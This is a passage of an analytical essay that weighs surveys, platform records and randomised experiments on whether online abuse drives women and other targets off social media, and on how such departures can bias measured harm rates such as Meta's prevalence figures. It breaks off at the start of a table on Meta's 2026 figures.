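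For each of fifteen online harms, respondents said whether they had seen it in the past year and, if so, whether anyone had directed it at them. Overall, men and women had seen harmful content about equally. More women had seen misogyny (53% against 48%), bullying and material promoting eating disorders. More men had seen hate speech (62% against 57%), misinformation, impersonation, threats of physical violence and doxing, which is publishing somebody's private details. (Stevens and colleagues describe women as 22% more likely than men to have seen misogyny, but this compares the odds. The ratio of the percentages is only about 1.1.)

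Differences between women and men were clearer in the abuse they received personally. Women were more often the targets of misogyny, cyberstalking and cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images), while men were more often the targets of hate speech, trolling and threats of physical violence.

Women were much warier than men of speaking up online. Only 23% were comfortable expressing political opinions, compared with almost 40% of men. For opinions on other subjects, such as television or music, the figures were 50% and 64%, and for challenging content they disagreed with, 22% and 40%. The same share of women and men, only 23%, were comfortable sharing photos of themselves.

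Women who feel uncomfortable sharing opinions online may still share them, and their discomfort may have causes other than abuse. Women might also be less comfortable than men arguing about politics at work or at a party, but the survey has no offline comparison. Stevens and colleagues found that people who feared online harms were on average 25% less comfortable sharing opinions, photos or other information, after allowing for gender, age and internet use. But they measured fear and comfort at the same time, so fear may reduce comfort, low comfort may increase fear, or something else, such as a dislike of conflict, may explain both.

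Among respondents who had some fear of receiving these harms, 59% of women and 41% of men said it made them less likely to share opinions online, and 54% of women and 40% of men said it made them less likely to share photos. However, women and men did not differ significantly in whether fear made them less likely to use social media at all. Women were more likely than men to have made an account private at some point (89% against 81%). In Britain, then, women and men differ mainly in what they do while they remain on social media.

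Since the sample came from Prolific rather than a social media platform, it could include a woman who had quit Instagram or X, but hardly someone like the novelist Stephanie Feldman, who withdrew from the internet altogether.

### Girls who "stopped or reduced"

The claim that abuse drives women off platforms draws heavily on *Abuse and harassment driving girls off Facebook, Instagram and Twitter* (2020), a press release from the children's rights charity Plan International. It reports that 58% of the girls surveyed had experienced online harassment or abuse. Of those, 19% (about 11% of all the girls surveyed) had stopped using the platform where it happened or had significantly reduced their use of it, and another 12% had changed how they expressed themselves.

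The market-research companies Ipsos and Kantar carried out the survey in April and early May 2020, questioning 14,071 girls and young women aged 15 to 25 in 22 countries. Most came from pools of people who had already agreed to take surveys. In its technical report, Plan International (2020) warns that the samples do not represent each country's girls, that girls without reliable access to a phone or the internet could not take part, and that it could not confirm that every respondent was female. Many countries were under lockdown at the time, when leaving a platform meant losing touch with friends, so girls who would normally have quit may have put up with more.

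The 19% figure includes both girls who left a platform and girls who used it less, but only those who left would be missing from a survey of its users. The *Report on online violence against girls and young women*, from the German online-safety initiative klicksafe, gives separate figures for the German part of the survey, where 11% of the affected girls used social media less, 9% stopped posting and 5% left the platform. Of the roughly 1,000 girls in the German sample, 70% had experienced harassment, so the 5% represents about 35 girls. If the same proportions applied in the other countries, roughly a third of the 19% would have left.

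Other evidence in the technical report suggests that complete withdrawal is unusual. The report cites *Tweets That Chill*, a 2019 study of politically active women in Indonesia, Colombia and Kenya by the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy. Many of the women in Kenya and Colombia slowed down or paused their social media activity after abuse, but in all three countries only 2–4% of respondents stopped engaging online completely. This is far below the 20% of women journalists who described withdrawing from all online interaction in 2020, though some of the journalists may have meant that they took a break of a few weeks or stopped replying to people.

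Plan International Canada's *One in ten girls faces harmful online experiences daily* (2024) reports that 19% of the Canadian girls in the 2020 research said they would stop posting content expressing their opinions. Some of them may never have actually stopped.

### A vendor's survey of 10,000 American women

Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) has the largest sample of women in a single country. Incogni, which sells a service that removes people's personal information from the internet, ran the survey with the National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist campaign group. Incogni questioned 10,000 adult women online from 8 to 16 January 2026, with quotas for age, ethnicity and place of residence.

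Of these women, 27% said that they had experienced online harassment, up from 23% a year earlier. Incogni then asked them what they had done about it:

- 50% had reported the abuse to the platform.
- 44% had "deleted or restricted" social media accounts.
- 39% had reduced their online activity or censored themselves.
- 32% had tried to remove personal information.
- 15% had contacted the police.
- 11% had done nothing.

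Women could choose several answers. Multiplying 27% by 44% implies that about 12% of American women have deleted or restricted an account because of harassment. We can't tell how many of them left, because a woman who closed her Facebook account and one who hid her posts from strangers would have chosen the same answer. Incogni describes harassed women as "dramatically more likely to self-censor or entirely disengage". But the question covered only actions after harassment, so there is no comparable rate for women who weren't harassed, and none of the answers meant going offline entirely.

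Incogni benefits if women worry about their personal information, and it advises readers to have that information removed. This is some reason to be cautious about its findings on personal data, such as that 79% of women think harassers use information they find online. It matters less for the answers about accounts, because Incogni published its questionnaire and readers can see how the wording limits those answers.

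The group who answered these questions was also unusual. Incogni asked women directly whether they had "ever personally experienced online harassment". In *Online Harassment 2017*, a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, Duggan (2017) instead asked 4,248 adults whether any of six things had happened to them, from offensive name-calling to stalking. By that measure, 37% of women had been harassed. Incogni's lower figure of 27% in 2026 doesn't mean that harassment fell, because Duggan found that only 36% of people who had experienced one of the six behaviours regarded their latest experience as online harassment. Even when that experience involved severe behaviour, such as stalking or physical threats, 28% said it was not harassment.

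Incogni's 27% are therefore probably women whose experiences were bad enough that they called them harassment, and who had more reason to lock or delete their accounts. In Duggan's survey, 61% of harassed people had ignored the latest incident. About a fifth of the rest, or about 9% of everyone harassed, had reported the person to a website or online service. Incogni's figure of 50% is higher partly because its question covered everything a woman had ever done, while Duggan asked about a single incident. The difference matters when estimating harm from complaints, because a woman who reports one incident in ten counts towards Incogni's 50%, but the platform receives reports of only a tenth of what happened to her.

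### Exit or silence?

Duggan also asked people whether they had changed their behaviour after seeing somebody else harassed. Seeing harassment had led 27% of American adults, and 45% of women aged 18 to 29, to refrain from posting something. It had led 13% of adults to stop using an online service.

The table sets the main figures side by side. "Mixed" means that a single answer covered people who left and people who stayed.

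| Source | Whose answers | Silence | Exit | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poynter on the 2020 survey | Women journalists | 30% censored themselves on social media | 20% withdrew from all online interaction | |
| Posetti and colleagues | Women in public life | 41% censored themselves on social media | No figure | |
| Plan International | Harassed girls, 22 countries | 12% changed how they express themselves | No separate figure | 19% stopped or greatly reduced use |
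| klicksafe | Harassed girls, Germany | 11% used social media less; 9% stopped posting | 5% left the platform | |
| Duggan | All US adults, after seeing others harassed | 27% held back a post | 13% stopped using a service | |
| Incogni | Harassed US women | 39% reduced activity or censored themselves | No separate figure | 44% deleted or restricted accounts |

Women falling silent online is better documented than women leaving. Every survey in the table has a figure for silence, and silence was more common than leaving in every survey that measured both. But the surveys measure silence loosely. They count both someone who held back a single post in 2014 and someone who has not mentioned politics for five years, and nobody knows what either would have written.

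The surveys probably understate how many women leave, because those who have left journalism, activism or the internet are the least likely to receive the questionnaires. Surveys of the general population are the least affected.

Duggan's figures allow a rough estimate of relative retention. Of the 18% of adults who had themselves experienced severe harassment, 30% had stopped using a service after seeing others harassed. Since 13% of all adults had done so, the rate among everyone else was about 9%. So 70% of the severely harassed had never quit a service for this reason, compared with 91% of other people, which gives a relative retention of about 0.77. At that level, a platform with a true harm rate of 12.5% would have a measured rate of 9.9%.

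This is a crude calculation. The question covered any online service at any time in a person's life, including forums and games, and some of those who quit may have gone back. People who spend a lot of time online have more services to quit and run into more harassment, so quitting and harassment would be correlated even if abuse drove nobody away. On any single platform, relative retention is probably closer to one. But the question leaves out people who quit because of abuse aimed at themselves rather than at others, and counting them could lower the ratio.

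The German figure implies a much smaller error. If 5% of harassed girls left a platform and nobody else did, a true rate of 12.5% would appear as about 12%. If 20% left, as the women journalists' answers might suggest, it would appear as 10.3%. These errors are smaller than those for the previous section's hypothetical platform, where half of the abused users left within six months. But most of the surveys average over everyone who has been harassed, including people who received a single insult. Departures probably distort measured rates more for severe harms, since severely harassed Americans were about three times as likely as others to have quit a service. The errors can also build up if the same people remain targets year after year.

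If most women who withdraw stop posting but remain users, counts of abusive posts may measure harm less reliably than user surveys, because researchers can still survey these women and ask why they stopped.

### Are women leaving the platforms?

If abuse were driving women off social media in large numbers, they should by now be scarcer there than men. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) provides a way to check. It surveyed 5,022 American adults between February and June 2025, using a random sample of home addresses and letting people answer online, by post or by phone. The trade magazine JCK gives the results by sex, as the share who said that they ever used each platform:

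| Platform | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 63% |
| Instagram | 55% | 44% |
| TikTok | 42% | 30% |
| Reddit | 23% | 29% |
| X | 16% | 25% |

American women as a whole are not leaving social media. Women outnumber men by a wide margin on three of the five platforms, including Facebook, which almost 60% of the harassed women in Incogni's survey named as a place where the abuse happened. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of adults using Instagram rose from 40% to 50%, and the share using TikTok rose from 21% to 37%. Pew Research Center urges caution about comparisons with its surveys before 2023, which it conducted by phone, but growth this large is unlikely to be entirely due to the change in method.

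X is a better candidate. If the population had equal numbers of women and men, these figures would make women about 39% of its American users. However, a gap in 2025 doesn't show that women left, since fewer may have joined. Some women may also have left for political reasons. The share of Democrats using X fell from 26% to 19% in two years while the share of Republicans rose from 20% to 24%, and American women are more likely than men to be Democrats. Showing that abuse drove women away would require knowing how many closed their accounts and why, which a count of current users doesn't include.

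The table can't rule out selective departure from the other platforms, since heavy departures by abused users changed women's share of the hypothetical platform by only two percentage points. A survey of 5,000 people would have trouble detecting such a small change, and new users could easily hide it. "Ever use" also counts a woman who stopped posting on Instagram after a stranger threatened her but still opens it once a month to look at her sister's photos. The figures are good evidence against a mass exodus of women, but they don't show whether the women who suffered the worst abuse are still on the platforms.

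### Men, LGBTQ people and ethnic minorities

Duggan found that slightly more men (44%) than women (37%) had experienced at least one of six kinds of harassment, and that men were about twice as likely to have been harassed over their politics. These findings don't fit a simple picture of men staying while women withdraw. Women more often faced harassment over their gender, and among people aged 18 to 29, 21% of women and 9% of men reported sexual harassment. Among people who had experienced any harassment, 35% of women and 16% of men found the latest incident extremely or very upsetting.

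Boys and men hold back too. Plan International UK's *Almost half of girls aged 11-18 have experienced harassment or bullying online* reports that, in a survey of 1,002 young people, 73% of girls and 59% of boys had done something to avoid criticism online, such as not posting or keeping their opinions to themselves. If boys' withdrawal is nearly as common as girls', comparing the two sexes will understate how many people abuse has silenced. *Tipping point* doesn't allow this comparison, because its published results cover only women, although its sample included 210 men.

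LGBTQ women report far more abuse than other women. In Incogni's survey, 55% had experienced online harassment, about twice the overall rate, and they more often described attacks by several people at once. In Plan International's survey, 56% of LGBTIQ+ girls who had been harassed said it was because of their gender identity or sexual orientation. There is much less evidence on whether they withdraw more. Among women whose personal information was online, Incogni found that 62% of LGBTQ women had tried to remove it, compared with 41% of all women. However, people can try to remove personal information without giving up their accounts.

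The pattern by ethnicity is less uniform. Incogni reports harassment rates of 33% for Black women, 33% for Hispanic women and 24% for White women. But the rate among Asian women was 27%, close to the average, and Middle Eastern and North African women did not report significantly more harassment than White women. Of the Asian women who had been harassed, 64% had feared for their physical safety, compared with 48% of victims overall, so a group's harassment rate can be a poor measure of how much its members fear for their safety. In Duggan's survey, 25% of Black adults had been harassed because of their race or ethnicity, compared with 10% of Hispanic adults and 3% of White adults.

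Despite this, Black and Hispanic Americans still use the platforms. In 2025, 62% of Hispanic adults and 54% of Black adults used Instagram, compared with 45% of White adults. Similarly, almost half of the Gen Z women in Incogni's survey had experienced harassment, yet 80% of adults under 30 used Instagram. People who use a platform more have more chances to encounter abuse there, which would produce this pattern whether or not abuse drives some of them away.

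Much of the evidence on harassment among Americans is also getting old. In a September 2020 survey, Pew Research Center (2021) found that 41% of adults had experienced harassment, the same as in 2017. But the share who had experienced severe harassment rose from 18% to 25%, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. In 2017, severely harassed people were much more likely to quit a service, so Duggan's figure of 13% for all adults may now be too low.

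## Do records of behaviour show that abuse drives people away?

When a woman says in a survey that abuse made her post less, she is comparing what she did with what she thinks she would have done otherwise. Researchers with a platform's records can compare people who were abused with similar people who weren't, and experimenters can randomly vary how much abuse people encounter. Both kinds of evidence give the survey answers some support, but the best-controlled experiments mostly followed people who saw abuse rather than its targets.

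### Wikipedia editors after a toxic comment

The largest study of records is *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023). It analysed all 57 million comments left on the user talk pages of 8.5 million editors over 20 years, in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian. Other people use a talk page to leave messages for a particular editor, so an insult there has a clear target. The researchers extracted the comments from each page's revision history, which preserves even those the owner later deleted.

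The study identified toxic comments with Perspective, a Google classifier trained on comments labelled by human raters. A comment counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six attributes, meaning that about eight in ten raters would have objected to it. Perspective's standard definition of toxicity includes being likely to make someone leave a discussion, so the study partly tests whether raters correctly guessed which comments drive people away.

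Smirnov and colleagues counted each editor's active days, meaning days with at least one edit, in the 100 days before a toxic comment and the 100 days after it. Comparing the two counts directly would be misleading, because toxic comments are often reactions to an edit and so come when people are unusually active. More than 40% of the English editors were active on the day before the comment. Their activity would probably have fallen even without the comment.

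To allow for this, the researchers picked a comparison group of editors who had received only nontoxic comments, choosing them so that the two groups had been equally active beforehand. The estimated effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

$$\Delta = (\text{after}_{\text{toxic}} - \text{before}_{\text{toxic}}) - (\text{after}_{\text{nontoxic}} - \text{before}_{\text{nontoxic}})$$

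Editors lost an average of 1.9 active days after a toxic comment in French, 1.2 in English and Russian, 0.6 in Spanish, 0.5 in German and 0.3 in Italian. Smirnov and colleagues summarise this as 0.5 to 2 days, and they warn against ranking the languages because the toxicity classifier may not apply the same standard in each. But among 50 randomly chosen recipients of a single toxic comment, some carried on as before, some paused and some never edited again.

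The total loss across all recipients ranges from 5 "human-years" on the Russian Wikipedia to 265 on the English one. These are years of active days, and a day can count as active with a single small edit, so the totals are a poor measure of hours of work lost.

The study also looked at who left for good. On the English Wikipedia, 47% of editors contribute only once, whereas only 0.7% of those who reach their hundredth contribution stop there. In all six languages, the risk of leaving was higher after a toxic comment, however many contributions the editor had made. Newcomers were the most vulnerable, and those who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who did not.

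Smirnov and colleagues then simulated what would happen to a cohort of new English editors if everyone faced this raised risk of leaving all the time. Almost nobody remained in the long run. When the simulated editors faced abuse only after their first two contributions, the number of active editors still fell substantially. The simulation assumes that the toxic comments cause all of the extra departures, which the records can't establish.

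### What else could explain the Wikipedia result

The April 2023 preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. The version published that December changed "reduce" in the title to "are associated with reduced".

The comparison already accounts for how active editors were, so a confounder would have to make some editors more likely than equally active ones both to receive a toxic comment and to stop editing. Smirnov and colleagues name an obvious candidate, a wider conflict over an article. An editor whose changes others keep undoing may get an angry message and quit, but might have quit without the message.

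For rejected edits to explain the whole gap among newcomers, rejection would have to make people 1.8 times less likely to continue, even if every newcomer who received a toxic comment had just had an edit rejected and no other newcomer had. If only half of the recipients, and still no other newcomers, had had an edit rejected, rejection would have to cut the chance of continuing by 89%. If 80% of the recipients and 30% of the other newcomers had, it would have to cut it by 70%. These effects are large but not absurd, since Smirnov and colleagues cite research that attributes Wikipedia's stalled growth mainly to the community rejecting newcomers' contributions. Rejection probably explains part of the gap, but it would have to be remarkably discouraging to explain all of it.

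Another possible confounder is that people who receive abuse may differ from those who don't. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) analysed nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the people who comment least write the most toxic comments on average, and they differ from prolific commenters from their first comment. If rude people attract rude replies, many recipients of toxic comments would have left early even without the abuse. On Reddit, the most active users are the most toxic, so the same mechanism could hide a real effect of abuse there.

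Misclassified comments probably make the Wikipedia estimate too low, since they generally shrank it in the researchers' tests. More severe comments were also associated with larger losses, as one would expect if the comments themselves caused some of them.

The records also miss people who leave because they expect abuse. Smirnov and colleagues cite a study in which most of the women activists who attended Wikipedia editing workshops later chose not to continue, mainly out of concern for their safety. A woman who left before anyone insulted her would look like an unharmed editor who lost interest. Her departure would raise the leaving rate among people who received no abuse, and so make abuse seem less important.

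### Women candidates in Brazil

Politicians are easier to track than most targets because they post in public. In *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections*, Koch, Ghawi and colleagues (2024) found Twitter accounts for 977 of the 4,292 women who stood, and kept the 445 whom other users had mentioned at least 100 times. They trained a classifier to detect misogyny in Portuguese, including remarks that praise a candidate's looks and ignore her politics. It flagged 263,900 of about 10 million tweets.

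For 143 candidates who received at least five misogynistic mentions a week, the researchers compared the number of these mentions in one week with the number of tweets the candidate sent the following week. An increase of one standard deviation in misogynistic mentions was associated with a decrease of 0.3 standard deviations in the candidate's tweets.

The method probably exaggerates the link between more attacks and fewer tweets. Before fitting the line, Koch and colleagues set aside each candidate's ordinary weeks, the cluster with few attacks and few tweets. This left 1,219 weeks, or 19.5% of the total. Discarding weeks when both numbers are low produces a downward slope even if attacks have no effect on tweeting.

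Suppose that attacks and tweeting are unrelated, and that each is high in one week out of ten. The method discards the 81% of weeks in which both are low, so every remaining week with few attacks has many tweets. Only one in ten of the weeks with many attacks has many tweets. A line fitted to the remaining weeks therefore slopes steeply downwards, even though attacks have not reduced tweeting. Fitting the line to all the weeks would show how much of the 0.3 remains.

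The study is more informative about the women missing from it. After the campaign began, 30 of the 445 candidates (about 7%) closed or hid their accounts or had them suspended, though suspensions are Twitter's decision. Koch and colleagues also point out that abuse had already kept some women from standing. Manuela D'Ávila, a former congresswoman, said she would not run in 2022 because of constant attacks on her and her family.

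The study includes no men, so for comparison Koch and colleagues cite research by Daniele and colleagues covering 12 years of Italian politics. In that research, women received on average three times as many attacks as comparable men, and attacked women were significantly less likely than attacked men to remain in politics.

### Targets who argue back

Other records show targets becoming more active. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022) followed the people who started 79,800 Twitter conversations for nine weeks. Those who received toxic replies were more likely than others to engage in the conversation, to reply toxically and to unfollow the people who had attacked them. Users with verified accounts, who at the time were mostly public figures, were less likely to engage or retaliate.

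*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined newcomers to hate and non-hate communities on Reddit. Toxic replies had no effect on whether newcomers kept participating in either kind of community. In the hate communities, replies containing hate speech were associated with a 3.1% rise in continued participation, presumably because newcomers took them as a welcome.

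These findings are compatible with the Wikipedia study. An insult on a user talk page interrupts an editor's unpaid work on the encyclopedia, but replying to an insult on Twitter adds to the user's recorded activity. A woman who spends an evening answering men who have insulted her will look highly engaged in the platform's records. Nine weeks may also be too short to detect the departure of someone who argues for months and then quits, as the novelist Stephanie Feldman did after months of threats. Post counts are therefore a poor short-term measure of harm, and permanent departure is a better outcome to track.

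### Changing at random what happens to the abuser

Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to receive abuse, but they can try to reduce it for a random half of its targets. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, sampled 6,000 tweets, 98% of which contained slurs about disability, while the rest denied the Holocaust. He reported a random half of them to Twitter for hateful conduct. Most of the tweets were replies, and the people they replied to spent about 10% more time on Twitter over the next three weeks if the tweet had been reported. The increase was 13.4% when human annotators had judged the tweet to be an attack. The users who posted the reported tweets did not become significantly less active.

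This design comes closest to testing whether abuse makes targets withdraw, but the size of the result is hard to believe. Reporting a tweet raised the chance that Twitter removed it by only 1.4 percentage points, from about 2.1% to 3.5%. Twitter also told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the accounts he reported, but he could see no sanctions against them. If Twitter acted against about 8% of the abusers and the reports helped nobody else, the targets of those 8% would have had to more than double their time on the platform to raise the average by 10%. Twitter may have sanctioned many more accounts, since it does not always announce its decisions. Otherwise, chance has probably inflated the estimate. Jiménez-Durán also did not measure time directly, but inferred it from how many tweets and likes each person produced.

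*Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) analyses an experiment by a campaign group in a country left unnamed to protect the group from reprisals. The group identified 1,020 victims of harassment on Twitter, many of them opposition supporters. For a random selection of these victims, it reported the harasser and sent a public or private message that condemned the harassment and supported the victim.

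Victims who received a private message of support became slightly more active (by 0.09 standard deviations), and victims who received a public one became slightly less active (by 0.06). Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. Ferrali and Larreguy attribute the decline to fear of retaliation, since public support draws attention to the victim. The harassers all remained active, and Twitter replied that the reported posts were not harassment. The experiment didn't reduce the abuse, so it can't show what abuse does to its targets. It does suggest that how exposed people feel affects how much they post, as the theory of chilling effects predicts.

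A law can change moderation for everyone at once, which a single experimenter can't do. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) fines platforms that fail to remove hateful posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that after the law, posts became less hateful and people used the moderated platforms more. This fits the idea that hate had been keeping some people away, but total use doesn't show whether the increase came from the people hateful posts had targeted.

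### Hiding toxic posts from the people who see them

The best-run experiments on toxic content study its audience. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter in July 2022, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic content from about half of them, chosen at random. It hid any post, comment or reply on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that a classifier scored above 0.3 for toxicity, which was 7% of what they would have seen, usually within half a second.

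The participants used the platforms slightly less when the extension hid toxic content. If that content drove ordinary users away, hiding it should have made them stay longer. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. The participants spent 1.8 minutes a day more on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

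A second experiment with 4,120 people helps explain this. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts again than to read neutral ones. People may read hostile posts they would prefer not to have seen. A platform that treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction would draw the wrong conclusion, as would a researcher who treats it as a sign that nobody is being hurt.

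The finding applies to people who were still on Twitter in 2022 and willing to click on an advertisement there. People whom abuse had already driven away could not see the advertisement, so hiding toxic posts from the remaining users can't show whether a less toxic platform would have kept the people who had left.

In a follow-up, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tracked 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit and hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group of them. Surprisingly, hiding the posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so a disrupted feed is unlikely to be the cause. Loneliness rose too, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds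 contained more posts from peers, so participants may have missed following what people they knew were arguing about. The researchers stress that toxic content does real harm, for example by contributing to violence against minorities. Their experiment measured the effect of filtering on the average viewer, and very little of what that viewer sees is abuse aimed at them.

Experiments that study leaving can also lose participants. In the 2022 study, 10.6% dropped out during the six weeks, at similar rates whether or not the extension was hiding posts. Losses were far larger in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested alternative ways of ranking feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit and reported less polarisation without a loss of engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed its extension between July and September 2024, only 9,386 kept it for at least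 a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the results describe people who were willing to keep the software.

### When the audience for abuse leaves

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, by the economist Aarushi Kalra, reports the experiment with the fewest problems of this kind. Kalra worked with an Indian video and image app similar to TikTok, which the study calls TipTop. From February 2023 until the end of the year, TipTop replaced the personalised feed of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service and did not know they were in one, so neither volunteering nor knowing about the test could distort the results. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

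The random feed cut the number of toxic posts that people saw by 27%, from about 19 a month to 14. It also cut the time they spent on the app by 35%, from nearly seven hours a month to about four and a half. The fifth of users who had previously seen the most toxic content cut back the most, viewing 23% fewer posts of any kind. In a survey of over 8,000 users, people in this group also reported spending more time on other platforms. The fifth who had seen the least toxic content did not cut back, even though the random feed showed them about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10.

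A platform's harm figures can therefore improve because people who enjoy abusive content have gone elsewhere. The heaviest viewers of toxic posts also shared 34% fewer of them, so anyone those posts attacked would have faced a smaller hostile audience on TipTop. This benefits people on the app, whereas losing the victims only makes the figures look better. But the count of toxic views falls in both cases, and some of the hostility may have moved to another app. To tell the two cases apart, a platform has to know which people left and what they had experienced there.

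Too few users left the platform completely to affect the estimates much. Those who left were similar to those who stayed on the characteristics Kalra could observe. The results also held under Lee bounds, which give the range of effects consistent with the most extreme assumptions about who dropped out.

The study can't show what happened to the people targeted by toxic posts. The posts were largely attacks on India's Muslim minority, but Kalra grouped users by what they had watched, not by whether they belonged to the group being attacked. A Muslim user who left the app in disgust and a bigoted user who got bored would both appear as people who viewed fewer posts. Most TipTop users also post nothing and barely interact with one another, so the app has little of the direct personal abuse that Wikipedia editors receive. Some users carried on as usual after being shown a few more toxic posts,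 but this is evidence only that viewers tolerate a modest increase, and even that is uncertain because the random feed also changed everything else they saw.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the designs by how well they isolate cause and effect, with the best first.

| Design | Source | Whom it followed | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform randomises feeds without asking for volunteers | *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* | Viewers | Fell most among heavy viewers of toxic posts |
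| Extension hides toxic posts at random | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Viewers who volunteered | Fell slightly |
| Researcher reports abusers at random | Jiménez-Durán | Targets | Rose about 10% |
| Campaign group supports victims at random | Ferrali and Larreguy | Targets | Rose with private support, fell with public |
| Law forces stricter moderation | Jiménez Durán and colleagues | All users | Rose |
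| Records of similar people, with and without abuse | Smirnov and colleagues | Targets | Fell, and more people left |
| Week-by-week records of targets only | Koch and colleagues | Targets | Fell, but the method favours this result |

The two top-ranked designs followed viewers, and no design that followed targets both randomised the abuse and changed it by much. Random reporting ranks below hiding because the reports had little effect on what Twitter visibly did. The evidence that abuse causes its targets to leave is therefore suggestive, and strongest for newcomers. I would not rely on any single estimate of how many leave.

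Correcting a harm figure doesn't require showing that abuse causes people to leave. The odds rule uses only the chances that harmed and unharmed people stay, whatever their reasons. If newcomers to Wikipedia leave because of a rejected edit rather than the insult that came with it, a survey of the remaining editors still misses them. Confounding weakens the Wikipedia study as evidence about cause, but it matters much less for estimating how many harmed people a survey will miss.

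For newcomers, a chance of continuing that is 1.8 times lower means a relative retention of about 0.56. This happens to match the hypothetical platform on which half of the abused users left and a true rate of 12.5% appeared as 7.4%. For experienced editors the error is much smaller. Only 0.7% leave after their hundredth contribution, so even if a toxic comment made them ten times as likely to leave, relative retention would be about 0.94. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians, cited by Smirnov and colleagues, 5% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing altogether, which gives a similar relative retention of 0.95 if nobody else stopped.

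In the experiments that hid toxic posts, people dropped out at similar rates whether or not they saw the posts, so relative retention among viewers was close to one. But dropping out meant leaving the study, not the platform, and the study lasted only six weeks. Relative retention can't be calculated for the Brazilian candidates, because Koch and colleagues did not compare how often women who received more abuse and women who received less gave up their accounts.

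Even the figure of 0.56 applies only when comparing editors at the same stage. Over a whole career on Wikipedia, people who have received a toxic comment are more active on average than people who haven't, because each edit can provoke one. Almost half of English editors leave after a single contribution, most of them too soon to have received any abuse. A survey of current editors could therefore find a higher rate of past abuse than the true rate among everyone who has ever edited, even though abused newcomers are the most likely to leave.

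## What do platform transparency reports miss?

In a transparency report, a platform publishes its own figures on harmful content and its response to that content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published its first in May 2018 and now issues one every six months. Its two best-known figures are prevalence, which Meta measures as the share of views that went to rule-breaking content, and the proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. When targets of abuse leave, prevalence tends to fall and the proactive rate tends to rise, which both look like progress.

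### How Meta computes prevalence

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes the method. A view is one showing of one piece of content to one person. Meta draws a sample of views from across Facebook or Instagram, and at least two reviewers judge whether the content in each one broke the rules. If they disagree, a third decides. Meta then estimates

$$\text{prevalence}=\frac{\text{views of violating content}}{\text{all views}}$$

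A prevalence of 0.07% means that 7 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta gives only an upper limit. The sample comes from the parts of the platforms that account for over 90% of views, and it doesn't cover every language. Ernst & Young examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated, but gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly.

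Meta samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Facebook (2019) defended this by arguing that content does harm by being seen, and compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. This is a good argument against counting posts. But a city's air stays as dirty when someone with asthma moves away, whereas much of the abuse aimed at a woman on a platform stops when she closes her account. Her own views then drop out of the calculation, as do everyone else's views of the abusive replies under her posts.

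Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, each of whom sees 1,000 pieces of content a month. Abusers target 20 of them, who each see 50 abusive replies to their own posts. For simplicity, assume nobody else sees the replies.

| What happens | All views | Abusive views | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Ten targets leave | 990,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| Ten targets stay but stop posting | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
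| Everybody views twice as much content | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

Prevalence halves if ten of 1,000 people leave, or if the same ten stay but go silent. In the last row, each target receives as much abuse as before, but prevalence halves because everyone scrolls further.

Departures alone are unlikely to explain why the measured prevalence of bullying on Facebook fell by more than half. Harris's *Facebook Lifts The Lid On More Data Amid Pressure For Greater Transparency* reports the first published figure, 0.14–0.15% for July to September 2021. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives 0.06–0.07% for the end of 2024. If a fifth of the targets had left for good and abusers had not replaced them, prevalence would have fallen only to about 0.12%. Targets who stayed but went silent could have added to the decline, since surveys find silence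 more common than leaving. Meta may also have become better at removing bullying. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

### The figures for the first half of 2026

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers January to June 2026. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories, with these exceptions:

| Category | Platform | End of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
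|---|---|---|---|
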